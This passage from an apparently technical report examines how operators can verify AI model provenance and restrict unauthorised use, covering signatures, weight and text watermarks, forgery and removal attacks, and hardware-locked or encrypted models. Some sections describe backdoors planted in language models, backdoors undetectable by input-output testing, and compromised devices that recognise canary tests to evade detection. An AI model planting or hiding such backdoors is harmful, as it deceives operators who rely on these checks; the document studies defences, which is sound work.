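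Sigstore's certificates also require trust in an identity provider. If the provider issues a token to the wrong person or loses control of an account, an impostor can sign as the laboratory. IBM uses its own provider for Granite, so it confirms its own identity without involving Google or GitHub. This is sensible for the bank, which has to trust IBM anyway if it runs IBM's model. The bank also has to trust Fulcio to issue certificates correctly, though the public log gives outsiders a chance to notice if it doesn't.

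In theory, the bank should not need to trust the hub it downloads the model from. CoSAI argues that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, because the hub can't produce the original maker's signature. This is true only if the maker signs the model and the bank requires that signature. NVIDIA's catalogue also includes other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama, which NVIDIA signs itself just before publication. That signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but it would still be valid if the weights had changed between leaving Meta and reaching NVIDIA.

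An OpenSSF proposal asks hubs to sign each model on upload, using the uploader's account as the identity and the hub as identity provider. Signing would take producers no effort, so it could quickly cover far more models than if each producer had to adopt the tool. But the proposal would have the same weakness on a larger scale. The hub would both store the models and confirm who had uploaded them, so an intruder who controlled it could replace a model and sign the replacement in the uploader's name. The log would record the false signature, but the uploader would have to notice it.

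The bank also has to trust the signer, because a bad model can carry a valid signature. CoSAI notes that a deployment policy can include rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them.

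## How far can a watermark be trusted as a reason to admit or refuse a model?

A signature check rejects the bank's own quantized copy of a model as well as a sabotaged copy. A watermark that survives quantization may also survive sabotage. Designers can choose how much change a watermark tolerates, but they can't restrict that tolerance to harmless changes, because reading the watermark doesn't show how a change affected the model's answers.

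The size of a change also doesn't predict how much damage it does. Quantization alters almost every weight and usually does little damage, but a single flipped bit ruined a language model in one of the tests in section 4. A watermark that survives quantization is therefore much better evidence that a model descends from another than that nobody has tampered with it.

### What each kind of evidence tolerates

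In the table, a robust watermark is one designed to survive editing, unlike the fragile kind mentioned in section 1. The entries show whether the evidence would still meet a gate's requirements.

| Model at the gate | Hash | Signature | Fragile watermark | Robust watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Quantized copy | Fails | Fails until someone signs the new version | Should fail | Usually passes |
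| Fine-tuned copy | Fails | Fails until someone signs the new version | Should fail | Depends heavily on the method |
| Merger with another model | Fails | Fails until someone signs the new version | Should fail | Depends on the method and on each model's share |
| Different model | Fails | Fails unless a trusted signer signed it | Fails | Fails, barring forgery or a chance match |

The hash and the signature differ only in what can run after a model changes. A stored hash matches only one version, while a signature check accepts any version the signer has signed. This makes updates easier, but it also lets in an old version with a known fault unless the policy bars that version by name.

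Fragile watermarks are useful mainly to people who don't have the model file. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called *ESF* that checks for tampering using only the model's answers, at positions in the text where the output is especially sensitive to changes in the model. It is meant to reveal unauthorised compression or a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs). This would suit a customer who rents access to a model. A gate that can read the weights would do better with a hash, which doesn't require altering the model.

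### The chance of admitting the wrong model

Suppose a watermark has *n* bits and the policy admits any model in which at least *m* of them match. If each bit of an unapproved model matches independently with probability *p*, the probability of false acceptance is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to i = n

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* matches. C(n, i) counts the ways to choose which bits match, pⁱ is the chance that those bits all match, and the last factor is the chance that none of the others do. If the policy requires every bit to match, only the final term remains, and the sum is pⁿ.

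An unrelated model has a probability *p* of 0.5 of matching each bit by chance, so it would match all 64 bits of a 64-bit watermark with probability 0.5⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If *p* is 0.8, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, roughly twelve trillion times as high. A value near 0.8 is realistic, since the unauthorised model in section 4 matched 78.47% of the signature.

The same formula gives the probability of admitting an approved model after an edit, if *p* is now the chance that each watermark bit survives. The table compares a policy that requires all 64 bits to match with one that allows up to six errors.

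| Bits that must match | Unrelated model (p = 0.5) | Related but unapproved model (p = 0.8) | Approved model after an edit (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 53% |
| At least 58 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.8% | Over 99.99% |

Under the strict policy, an edit that leaves each bit with a 99% chance of survival still causes a false rejection almost half the time. Tolerating six errors nearly eliminates these rejections, and an unrelated model still has almost no chance of being admitted. But the related model now gets in about once in 55 attempts instead of less than once in a million. A designer who assumed that every unapproved model matches each bit at random would miss this added risk.

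Lengthening the watermark to 256 bits, while allowing the same share of errors (24), reduces the related model's chance of passing to about three in a million. The operator should still measure *p* on the most difficult models, such as other companies' fine-tuned versions of the same base model, before choosing a threshold. The formula also assumes that the bits are independent, which may not be true of the design in section 4.

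### A watermark made from a hash

A forger doesn't have to wait for a chance match. With some older watermarks, a forger can produce a counterfeit key that appears to read a new watermark from somebody else's model, without changing a single weight. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, present NeuralMark as a defence against this and against overwriting, in which an attacker embeds a second watermark to destroy the first. The owner marks a model as follows:

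1. The owner generates a secret key, which is a table of random numbers, and hashes it. The resulting string of bits is the watermark.
2. The owner lays the watermark end to end along the weights of a chosen layer, keeps each weight that falls on a 1 and sets aside the rest. This filtering leaves about half the weights. Repeating it, four times by default, leaves about a sixteenth.
3. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups to get a shorter list of numbers.
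4. Training adjusts the model until multiplying this list by the key gives the bits of the watermark.

The training loss has the same form as DeepAttest's. The new feature is a watermark that depends on the key and determines which weights store it. Suppose a layer has 16 weights, the owner's watermark is 1010 and an attacker's is 0110. After one round of filtering, each watermark is left with eight weights, four of which are shared. After two rounds, each is left with four, and none are shared. The attacker can therefore embed a second watermark while barely changing the weights that hold the first.

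To pass verification, the watermark must be the hash of the key, and at least 88.29% of its bits must match, which means 227 bits for a 256-bit watermark. The hash requirement stops a forger from choosing a convenient watermark and working back to a key. Yao and colleagues prove that the probability of a forger's new key reaching the matching threshold is below 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

The proof uses the formula above with *p* at 0.5. That value is reasonable for someone trying new keys, since the output of a good hash function is effectively random. The proof doesn't cover a model that resembles the marked one. If such a model matched each bit with probability 0.8, the same threshold would admit it about once in 6,000 attempts.

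Yao and colleagues compared NeuralMark with three older ways of marking weights. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The fine-tuning row shows each method's worst result.

| Share of watermark bits that matched | NeuralMark | Older methods |
|---|---|---|
| Forged watermark, on an unaltered model | 49% | 51–53% for one, 100% for two |
| Original watermark, after the most heavily weighted overwriting | 100% | 50–59% |
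| Original watermark, after fine-tuning | 100% | 70–82% |

NeuralMark's watermark also stayed almost fully readable under pruning, in which the researchers set a growing share of the marked layer's weights to zero. A more aggressive overwriting attack reduced the match to 92%, still above the threshold, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two percentage points. The attacks that erased the watermark reduced the classifier's accuracy from about 94% to 75% or less.

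These results are good for an owner but less reassuring at a gate, as the fine-tuning test shows. The researchers replaced the part of the classifier that chooses the answer and retrained the model on a different collection of pictures. The model had learned to sort pictures into 100 classes and now sorted them into ten, but every bit of its watermark still matched. A gate checking for that watermark would not have detected the change.

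NeuralMark has also been tested much less on text than on images, and the larger of its two text models, GPT-2 Medium, is tiny by current standards. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on larger language models for another method that reads the mark directly from the weights. Detection stayed at 100% after quantization to 8 or 4 bits, except in one 4-bit test of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where it fell to 84%.

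### Marks that a verifier reads from text

Much recent work on watermarking open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, concerns a different kind of mark, which the publisher puts in the weights and a verifier detects in the text the model generates. A gate could check for such a mark by having the model generate test passages before approving the model.

The early evidence was discouraging. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, evaluated the existing methods against quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning, and found that they were not durable. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, report better results with a method that changes only the last layer, where the model scores each possible next token. The change slightly favours certain tokens, and which ones it favours depends on the context. To test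 a text of *T* tokens, the verifier computes

score = (1/T) · Σ log(probability under the marked model / probability under the original)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text. A high score means that the marked model would have been more likely than the original to write it.

OpenStamp recognised at least 99% of passages from marked models, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits made no real difference. After Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, the test still recognised all its news-style passages but only 70% of its answers to instructions. The decision to admit or refuse a model could therefore depend on what the model is prompted to write during the check.

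*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested OpenStamp on passages of 64 tokens instead of 200. Detection was between 85.6% and 94.8% after 8-bit quantization or after pruning 30% of the weights. A short round of fine-tuning with LoRA adapters reduced it to 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other. Shorter texts give the verifier less evidence, which probably explains why quantization reduced detection more here than in the original tests.

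Their theory limits how much evidence an edit can destroy. Let *d* be the list of amounts that the watermark adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and *r* the list of amounts that a later edit adds. Write osc for the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. The edit can change the expected evidence per token by at most

osc(d) · tanh(osc(r)/4)

If the watermark's gap is 2 and the edit's gap is 1, for example, the evidence can fall by at most 0.49 per token. The actual change depends mostly on which tokens the edit favours. The watermark weakens if the edit shifts probability toward tokens that carry little watermark evidence, and strengthens if the edit happens to favour the same tokens as the watermark. A small fine-tune can therefore weaken the watermark more than a larger one.

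Low detection rates matter less for a gate than for someone who has found a single suspicious text, because a gate can collect more passages from the model. Suppose 1% of unmarked passages and 11.6% of the fine-tuned model's passages pass the watermark test. A gate that collects 100 passages and requires at least six to pass would admit the fine-tuned model about 98% of the time and an unmarked model about once in 1,900 attempts.

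This calculation depends on the 1% figure, which may not hold for a model from another source. Bakshi and colleagues warn that typical scores on unmarked text vary with who or what wrote it, so no single calculation gives a valid false-positive rate for every source. Shekhar and colleagues found no false positives in 500 passages for each model, but those passages came from the unmarked versions of the same models. If a model from another source favoured the same tokens as the watermark, its passages would keep scoring too high, and requesting more of them would only add to the false evidence of a watermark.

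OpenStamp would also be awkward to run on a device. The verifier needs both the marked model and the original to score each passage. The original must stay secret, since comparing the two would reveal the watermark, so the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the developer offer detection as an online service, but a gate would then have to contact the developer.

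### Merging with an unmarked model

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, often by averaging them. It takes little compute and is popular. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. Merging also severely weakens watermarks. When the team merged a watermarked Llama model in equal parts with its unmarked original, detection of the GaussMark watermark fell from about 89% to 34%.

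Scharff and colleagues' remedy is to simulate merging during training. At each step, the program mixes the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, checks how well the mixture carries the watermark, and adjusts the marked model accordingly. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, and quality was no worse than with ordinary training for the same watermark.

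Fine-tuning still reduced watermark detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Merging two models fine-tuned from the watermarked one recovered some of the loss.

A watermark that survives merging is better for a publisher who wants to trace text back to a model, but it may be worse for a gate. The training makes the watermark readable even when half the weights come from an unmarked model, so a gate that accepts it would admit a mixture of the laboratory's model and one from an unknown source. The bank would need to find out what the other model was before deciding whether the mixture is acceptable.

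### Forging a mark and removing one

Whether forgery or removal matters more depends on how the gate uses the watermark. If the gate admits only marked models, as a device maker's would, an attacker has to forge a mark or start from a marked model and alter it. A gate might instead refuse models that carry a particular mark, for instance because an owner has reported them stolen or a state has banned them. An attacker can defeat that gate by removing the mark.

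The absence of a mark is a poor reason to admit a model, because the mark may have been removed and many models never had one. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, examined ten recent methods for recognising a language model from its behaviour. They completely bypassed all ten while keeping the models useful. Earlier tests of these methods had mostly covered ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and merging, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence that a method can withstand a determined opponent.

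Forgery has been studied less in large language models. *iSeal* (2025) notes that methods that rely on a model's existing traits, rather than an added mark, offer no protection against it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes tying each fingerprint to a specific target signature as a defence against false claims. NeuralMark's result against forgery is encouraging, but it comes from an image classifier and assumes that the verifier is completely trustworthy.

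A gate also uses its secrets more often than an owner does. *iSeal* warns that an owner who reveals a secret prompt and its expected answer in one lawsuit may help a thief defeat the fingerprint before the next. A gate may run its test every time a model loads, or every few seconds, on a machine the attacker holds, so its secrets have many more chances to leak.

### A court can wait

Most watermarks were designed for ownership disputes, where designers could assume that somebody would examine the result. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that gives every licensee a differently marked copy of a model so that the owner can trace a leak. Each copy carries a code with 16 positions and four possible values per position, which allows more than four billion combinations. The owner trains a set of small adapters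 once and then merges a different selection into each copy, which avoids the separate fine-tuning that DeepAttest needed for every device.

In tests on five models, the method identified the watermark with up to 100% accuracy from the weights and at least 98.8% from the outputs. Liu and colleagues expect the owner to query a suspicious service first, then obtain the weights, perhaps through a court order, and examine them directly, which can correct a mistake made in the first stage. They also include a comparison with the unmarked original so that the owner doesn't accuse a licensee over a model that has no watermark.

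NeuralMark's answer to overwriting depends on the same kind of process. In the overwriting tests, the attacker's watermark was also fully readable, so the model contained two valid marks. Yao and colleagues argue that the true owner can show a trusted third party an earlier version with only the original mark, whereas the attacker can't produce a version with only the counterfeit. This defence works if a judge can ask both sides for their earlier versions, but not at a gate, where only one model is available and there is no one to ask.

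A court hears few cases, while a gate at a hub might check every upload. If the gate wrongly refused 1% of the 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, it would block 400 of them. When a match is unclear, a court can ask for dated training records or an expert's opinion, but a gate with a fixed threshold has to admit or refuse the model, usually within seconds.

An operator can soften this by allowing a third result besides admitting or refusing the model. If the bank's new model has a doubtful watermark, the gate could keep the previous version running and send the new one to an employee for review. Oesch and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a disconnected device may continue to do while nobody can verify it. A third result works well when there is an approved version to fall back on, but it is harder to use on a device that holds only one model. An attacker might also provoke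 doubtful results to keep an outdated version in use.

### Where a model came from and whether it is safe

Suppose an employee of the laboratory plants a backdoor before the official release, or the training data contains an error that nobody notices. The laboratory then watermarks and signs the model as usual. The watermark is genuine and the signature is valid, so the bank's gate admits the model. None of the four criteria in Baidu's policy would catch the problem, because they concern the watermark and the signer, not the model's behaviour.

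The usual reply is that provenance still narrows the search for whoever caused the harm. If a valid signature covers the exact bytes that the bank is running, nobody changed them after the laboratory signed, so the fault must have entered through the laboratory's staff, data, suppliers or signing process. The bank then knows whom to contact, and other customers can check whether they have the same version. Being traceable also gives the laboratory a reason to be careful.

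A robust watermark does much less to narrow the search for whoever added a backdoor. It shows that the model probably descends from the laboratory's, but anyone who has handled it since could have added the backdoor without disturbing the mark. The laboratory could fairly deny responsibility, and the watermark would not show whether the denial was true. An operator who expects to need this kind of accountability should therefore require a signature, and use the watermark as supporting evidence that an adapted version came from the model its maker names.

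Operators can add behavioural tests for faults that provenance can't reveal. Oesch and colleagues suggest periodically sending each device canary inputs, which are questions with known correct answers, and flagging devices that answer wrongly. They consider such tests the main way to detect a backdoor that arrives through the official release process. But they point out that a limited set of questions can miss the backdoor's trigger, and that a compromised device may recognise the questions and answer them correctly.

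Running more tests is not enough to show that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger appears in one ordinary input in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen tests will miss it 99% of the time, and an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds on earlier theoretical work to show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be undetectable to anyone who tests only a model's inputs and outputs. This result doesn't rule out every form of detection, because a gate that holds the model file can also inspect its structure and weights.

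Ngo and colleagues also use a backdoor as a watermark. A watermark made with hidden training data works like a backdoor, because the model learns a secret response to a secret input. A scanner that searches for backdoors might therefore flag the owner's watermark, and an operator who ignores all such alarms in watermarked models could miss a real backdoor.

Behavioural tests still catch many ordinary faults, and they are most useful when combined with a signature. A tester can examine one version of a model and sign a report that contains its hash, and every bank that runs those exact bytes can rely on that report. With a watermark alone, the model that passed the tests and the model a bank is about to run could be different modified versions of the same original, so the bank would have to repeat the tests on its own copy.

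## Can a model be made unusable without permission instead?

The gates described so far can't stop a thief from running a copied model on a machine that has no gate. The owner can prevent this by distributing a model that works only with a secret or on approved hardware. Unlike a watermark gate, which protects a device from unapproved models, such a lock protects the model from use on unapproved devices.

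A model's owner can encrypt the weights and give the key only to machines that prove what they are running. The owner can also scramble part of the model's calculation so that only a chip with the right key gets sensible results, or make each customer's copy depend on a personal secret. Companies already offer encrypted models, but the other two methods are still research designs.

### Releasing the key to an approved machine

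Suppose the laboratory wants to sell the bank a proprietary model, but the bank won't send its customers' letters to the laboratory's servers. If the laboratory handed over the weights, the bank could copy them. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to a blueprint for such cases proposes that the laboratory deliver an encrypted model. The bank would run it on its own machines but couldn't read the weights, and the laboratory wouldn't see the letters or the answers.

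Before delivery, the laboratory encrypts the weights and packages the program that will run them. It also writes a release policy that lists the hardware and software it approves. The policy identifies software by its measurements, which are hashes taken as the software starts. A key broker, a service outside the machine, holds the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describe what happens next:

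1. The bank's Kubernetes cluster starts the laboratory's program in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the bank's administrators can't read it.
2. The virtual machine asks the broker for the model's key.
3. The virtual machine receives a nonce, a random number that is good for this request only.
4. An agent in the virtual machine collects signed reports on the processor, the GPU and the software, and returns them with the nonce.
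5. The broker passes the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with the approved values. The service may ask the chip's manufacturer to verify the hardware reports.
6. If everything matches, the broker issues a token, which the agent uses to request the key.
7. The broker sends the key to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering letters.

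The broker withholds the key if the firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off or the evidence is stale. The evidence must include the new nonce, so nobody can get the key by replaying an earlier response.

This arrangement has the same four parts as a gate, but the evidence is about the machine, and the policy belongs to the model's owner. Encryption stops the model from running without permission. Unlike DeepAttest, the broker does not have to abort anything when it refuses a request, because the bank holds only unreadable files.

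The weights must also reach the GPU without being exposed. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the processor's TEE encrypts them before they go to the GPU. The GPU then does the last decryption and keeps the weights in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls isolate from the host.

An intermediary could still try to obtain the model's key by sending the broker genuine evidence from another machine. The Weight Custody Manifest, a preliminary open standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, addresses this. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains the method in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The approved machine includes a temporary public key in its evidence, and the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that machine can decrypt it. The intermediary therefore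 can't read the key the broker sends back.

### Gemini on customers' own servers

Google offers its Gemini models in this form through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs its cloud in customers' data centres. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among early adopters. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to confidential virtual machines and remote attestation as protection for the weights. In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers with its Blackwell GPUs, and said that models from SpaceXAI would follow.

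Smaller companies are doing the same. ElevenLabs says on a page by the security company Fortanix, *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners*, that the technology lets customers in government, healthcare and finance run ElevenLabs models on their own servers.

The protection reduces speed only slightly on recent hardware. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Turning on confidential computing, the industry's name for this use of TEEs, reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. The average across the 14 settings tested was about 96% of normal performance, below the 98% NVIDIA advertises. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

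NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the design does not protect against, including faults in the inference program, a dishonest administrator at the key-release service, and physical attacks on the hardware (a weakness of TEEs in general). A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Siddique notes that an approved program with a function that exports the weights can still export them after attestation.

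The bank takes on a different risk because it can't inspect the encrypted weights for a backdoor. It also can't fine-tune them unless the laboratory approves a program for that purpose. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect the bank from a malicious program supplied by the laboratory either. Encryption therefore doesn't replace the signature check in section 5, and the Weight Custody Manifest has an optional link to OMS so that an operator can use both.

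The new standard has had little public testing. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that all 91 checks in the standard's public test suite pass, but these checks use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

### Keys made from the hardware itself

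The owner doesn't need a broker if the approved device can produce the key from its own physical traits. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues call this hard locking in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. The owner transforms the weights with a key computed from the device, and the device recomputes the key to reverse the transformation when it loads the model. The small models in their tests took roughly a second longer to load, and the time grows in proportion to the model's size.

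The security of a hard lock depends on how hard the trait is to guess. A memory chip's state at power-on gives more than 256 bits of unpredictability, but reading it requires firmware support that is still missing. A GPU's timing on a series of operations is available now but gives fewer than 20 bits, or about a million possibilities. Testing one possibility took 1.3 seconds with the strongest transformation, so a single machine could try them all in about 16 days.

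Clifford and colleagues also tried soft locking, in which the owner trains the model to work well in the configuration that suits approved hardware, such as a certain number format, and badly in another. The training loss is

L = Lₐ + λ(ε − Lᵤ)²

where Lₐ is the model's error in the approved configuration, Lᵤ is its error in the unapproved one, ε is the error the owner wants there, and λ sets how much the second term counts. When they used pruning as the configuration, a ResNet-50 image classifier reached 92% to 94% on CIFAR-10 with approval and 10% or 11% without it, which is about what guessing would give.

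Results for number formats were less consistent. In one case the lock reduced accuracy for approved users by 41 percentage points. An unapproved machine can also imitate the approved format, though doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model in the tests. Soft locking therefore slows unauthorised use but doesn't prevent it.

### Scrambling the calculation

An accelerator can also hold a key and apply it during the calculation, without restoring the original weights. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an early example, HPNN (hardware-protected neural network), in 2020. For each chosen neuron (a unit that computes one value), a key bit determines whether the hardware flips the value's sign, and the owner trains the model with the correct flips in place. In later tests on a language model, researchers recovered every bit of an HPNN-style key.

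*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published at the AAAI conference in 2026, applies the idea to large language models. These models are hard to disable because they have so much spare capacity. Removing a quarter of the layers from one Llama 2 model, for instance, reduced its performance only slightly. LLA therefore targets the few neurons that produce unusually large values, which matter far more than the rest.

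The lock is in the feed-forward part of one transformer block, where one layer of weights expands a list of values and a second layer shrinks it. The accelerator shuffles the values between the layers, and the owner stores the second layer's weights in an order that matches the shuffle. Suppose four values are 5, 1, 0 and 2, and their weights are 2, 3, 4 and 1. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 15. The owner publishes the weights in the order 4, 2, 1, 3. An accelerator with the key reorders the values to 0, 5, 2, 1 and still gets 15. Without the key, the values stay in their original order and the sum is 28.

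Shuffling alone would be weak, because someone who put a few important values back in place might recover most of the model's ability. LLA therefore mixes the chosen values together first, so that no small group matters much more than the others. The locked part computes

Y = σ(X·W₁·P) · R · K · (Kᵀ·Rᵀ·Pᵀ·W₂)

Here X is the input, W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weights, and σ is the function applied between them. P moves the important neurons to the front, R mixes their values, and K shuffles them according to the key. A superscript T marks the matrix that undoes a step. The owner multiplies out each pair of brackets and publishes the results as ordinary-looking weights, while K stays in the accelerator. With the right key, all the steps cancel and the model's output is unchanged.

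In the accelerator, K is a network of switches that either pass two values straight through or swap them. A group of 16 values needs seven stages of eight switches, or 56 key bits, which is 3.5 bits per neuron. Locking 2,048 neurons takes 7,168 bits and adds less than 0.1% to the model's arithmetic.

Li and colleagues tested four models from NVIDIA's Minitron family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

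| Model | MMLU, right key | Perplexity, right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | 54.6% | 5.44 | Unusable |
| Minitron 8B | 60.9% | 3.14 | Unusable |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W | 58.2% | 4.32 | Unusable |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 65.2% | 1.73 | Unusable |

With the right key, the lock cancels out and the models score the same as the originals. With random keys, the researchers described the average result over ten keys as "unusable" in every configuration they tried. HPNN's method did only slight damage in most of the same configurations.

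Li and colleagues also let attacks on the key run for up to two hours each. The attacks put at most 86% of the locked neurons back in their original places when 256 were locked, and at most 38% when 8,192 were locked. This is encouraging for the larger keys, but a thief could spend far more than two hours on a valuable model. They acknowledge that someone with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked block. They ran the tests on a workstation with an ordinary GPU, so the 0.1% is a count of extra calculations, not a measurement of a chip with the lock built in.

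LLA's low overhead is a smaller advantage than the paper suggests. The paper treats TEEs as having high overhead, but in NVIDIA's tests on recent server GPUs, TEEs reduced throughput by less than 8%. LLA would be more useful on accelerators that have no TEE, if their makers added the locking module.

### A passport for each customer

Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, lock image classifiers to individual customers without special hardware. Each customer gets a slightly different copy of the model, a passport and a certificate. The passport is a set of numbers that the model needs in some of its normalization layers, which keep the values passing through a network within a useful range. Such a layer computes

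output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the values x and σ is now their standard deviation. An ordinary model stores γ and β with its other weights. CHIP's passport layers compute them from the passport, so a wrong passport rescales the values wrongly and the errors spread through the rest of the network.

Xu and colleagues found that a network tends to smooth out small differences between passports, so they added a direct connection from the passport to γ and β. Without this connection, one customer's model reached 92.51% accuracy when given another customer's passport.

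The owner also wants every copy to carry the same watermark, as proof of ownership, and derives the watermark's bits from a hash of the passport. With an ordinary hash, each new passport would produce a new watermark, and the owner would have to train a new model for every customer. CHIP avoids this by using a chameleon hash, which takes a second number, *r*, as well as the message. Whoever holds a secret key can choose *r* so that a different message gives the same hash. In Krawczyk and Rabin's 1998 design, the hash is

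H(m, r) = gᵐ · hʳ mod p, where h = gˣ

and *x* is the secret key. Take *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 3, so that *h* = 8. The message 4 with *r* = 5 gives a hash of 3. To get the same hash for the message 7, the owner needs 7 + 3*r* to leave the same remainder as 4 + 3 × 5 when divided by 11, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. The answer is *r* = 4, and the hash is again 3. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody can feasibly find a matching *r* without *x*.

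In CHIP, the message is a digest of the passport, and each customer's *r* is the certificate. The owner's own *r* encodes a readable copyright notice, which helps distinguish the owner's claim from a customer's. To make a customer's copy, the owner adjusts only the passport and a few small layers of the master model. Producing five copies took about 6.5 minutes for AlexNet and 10 minutes for ResNet-18 on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Training the master model took more than three times as long as training an unprotected one.

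Xu and colleagues tested these two networks on four image datasets. The table shows accuracy for the versions with batch normalization, the more common of the two kinds they tried.

| Pictures | AlexNet, unprotected | AlexNet, right passport | ResNet-18, unprotected | ResNet-18, right passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.09% | 91.48% | 95.00% | 94.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.79% | 68.78% | 76.39% | 76.64% |
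| Caltech-101 | 72.20% | 71.69% | 70.68% | 72.60% |
| Caltech-256 | 44.15% | 44.82% | 53.73% | 55.07% |

The lock therefore barely lowers accuracy for a customer with the right passport. To test wrong passports, the researchers made five customer copies of the ResNet-18 model for CIFAR-10. With its own passport, each copy performed about as well as the unprotected model, but its accuracy was below 21% with any of the other four. On AlexNet, accuracy averaged 10.15% across 100 random passports, no better than guessing among ten classes.

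But random guesses are a weak test, because an attacker with a valid passport and 30% of the training data could create a very different passport that still ran AlexNet at 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A dishonest customer can also give a passport away with the model, since it is only data. The owner can identify that customer by trying every customer's passport on the leaked copy, but the copy still works. CHIP has been shown to work on image and graph classifiers, which are much smaller than the models in LLA's tests.

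### How the locks compare with a gate

The table compares the locks with a watermark gate, using AttestLLM's figures for the gate's runtime overhead. The overheads come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| | Encrypted weights and attested key release | LLA | CHIP, on the customer's device | Watermark gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets from a copied file | Unreadable data | Weights that give useless answers | A model that fails without its passport | A working model for any device without the gate |
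| Can other models run on the device? | Yes | Yes, if the chip's owner allows it | Yes | Only if they satisfy the policy |
| Cost per inference | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput | Less than 0.1% more arithmetic | About a third more time | 8.3–9.3% more time per token |
| How to revoke a licence | The broker refuses the next request for the key | No procedure for a key already in a chip | None for copies already delivered | Change the gate's policy or stored keys |

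None of the locks stops a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers. Nor does a lock stop a reseller from swapping in another model, since it affects only the model it is built into. An owner who fears theft needs a lock, but a vendor who fears this kind of swap needs a check that runs before any model is allowed to start.

LLA may need both a lock and a check on models before they run. Its security analysis assumes that an attacker can't run an unauthorised model on the accelerator, but the locking module itself lets other models' values pass through unchanged. If LLA's security depends on that assumption, the accelerator's maker would have to block unauthorised models to protect the lock's key, and customers could no longer run models of their own choice.

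Permission is hardest to revoke when the customer already has everything needed to run the model. An accelerator containing LLA's key is a permanent licence for the models locked with that key, although the owner could lock later models with a new one. (Licensing whole chips, which would control far more than one owner's models, is a separate proposal.) CHIP has the same problem when the model runs on a customer's device, but not when the owner runs it online and checks passports as customers connect. In a simulation of 400 requests, CHIP accepted all 100 genuine passports and rejected all 300 forgeries. A cancelled passport would still produce the right hash, so the server would also need a list of cancelled passports.

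A key broker can cut off a customer, but not necessarily at once. If attestation happens only at start-up, the bank could keep using the model after its licence ended by never restarting the program. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the program to renew its permission at fixed intervals, and to stop serving and erase the key if renewal fails. This depends on a clock that the bank can't slow down, the same requirement that caused trouble for DeepAttest. Siddique also warns that the sample code doesn't prove that a real machine has erased its key.

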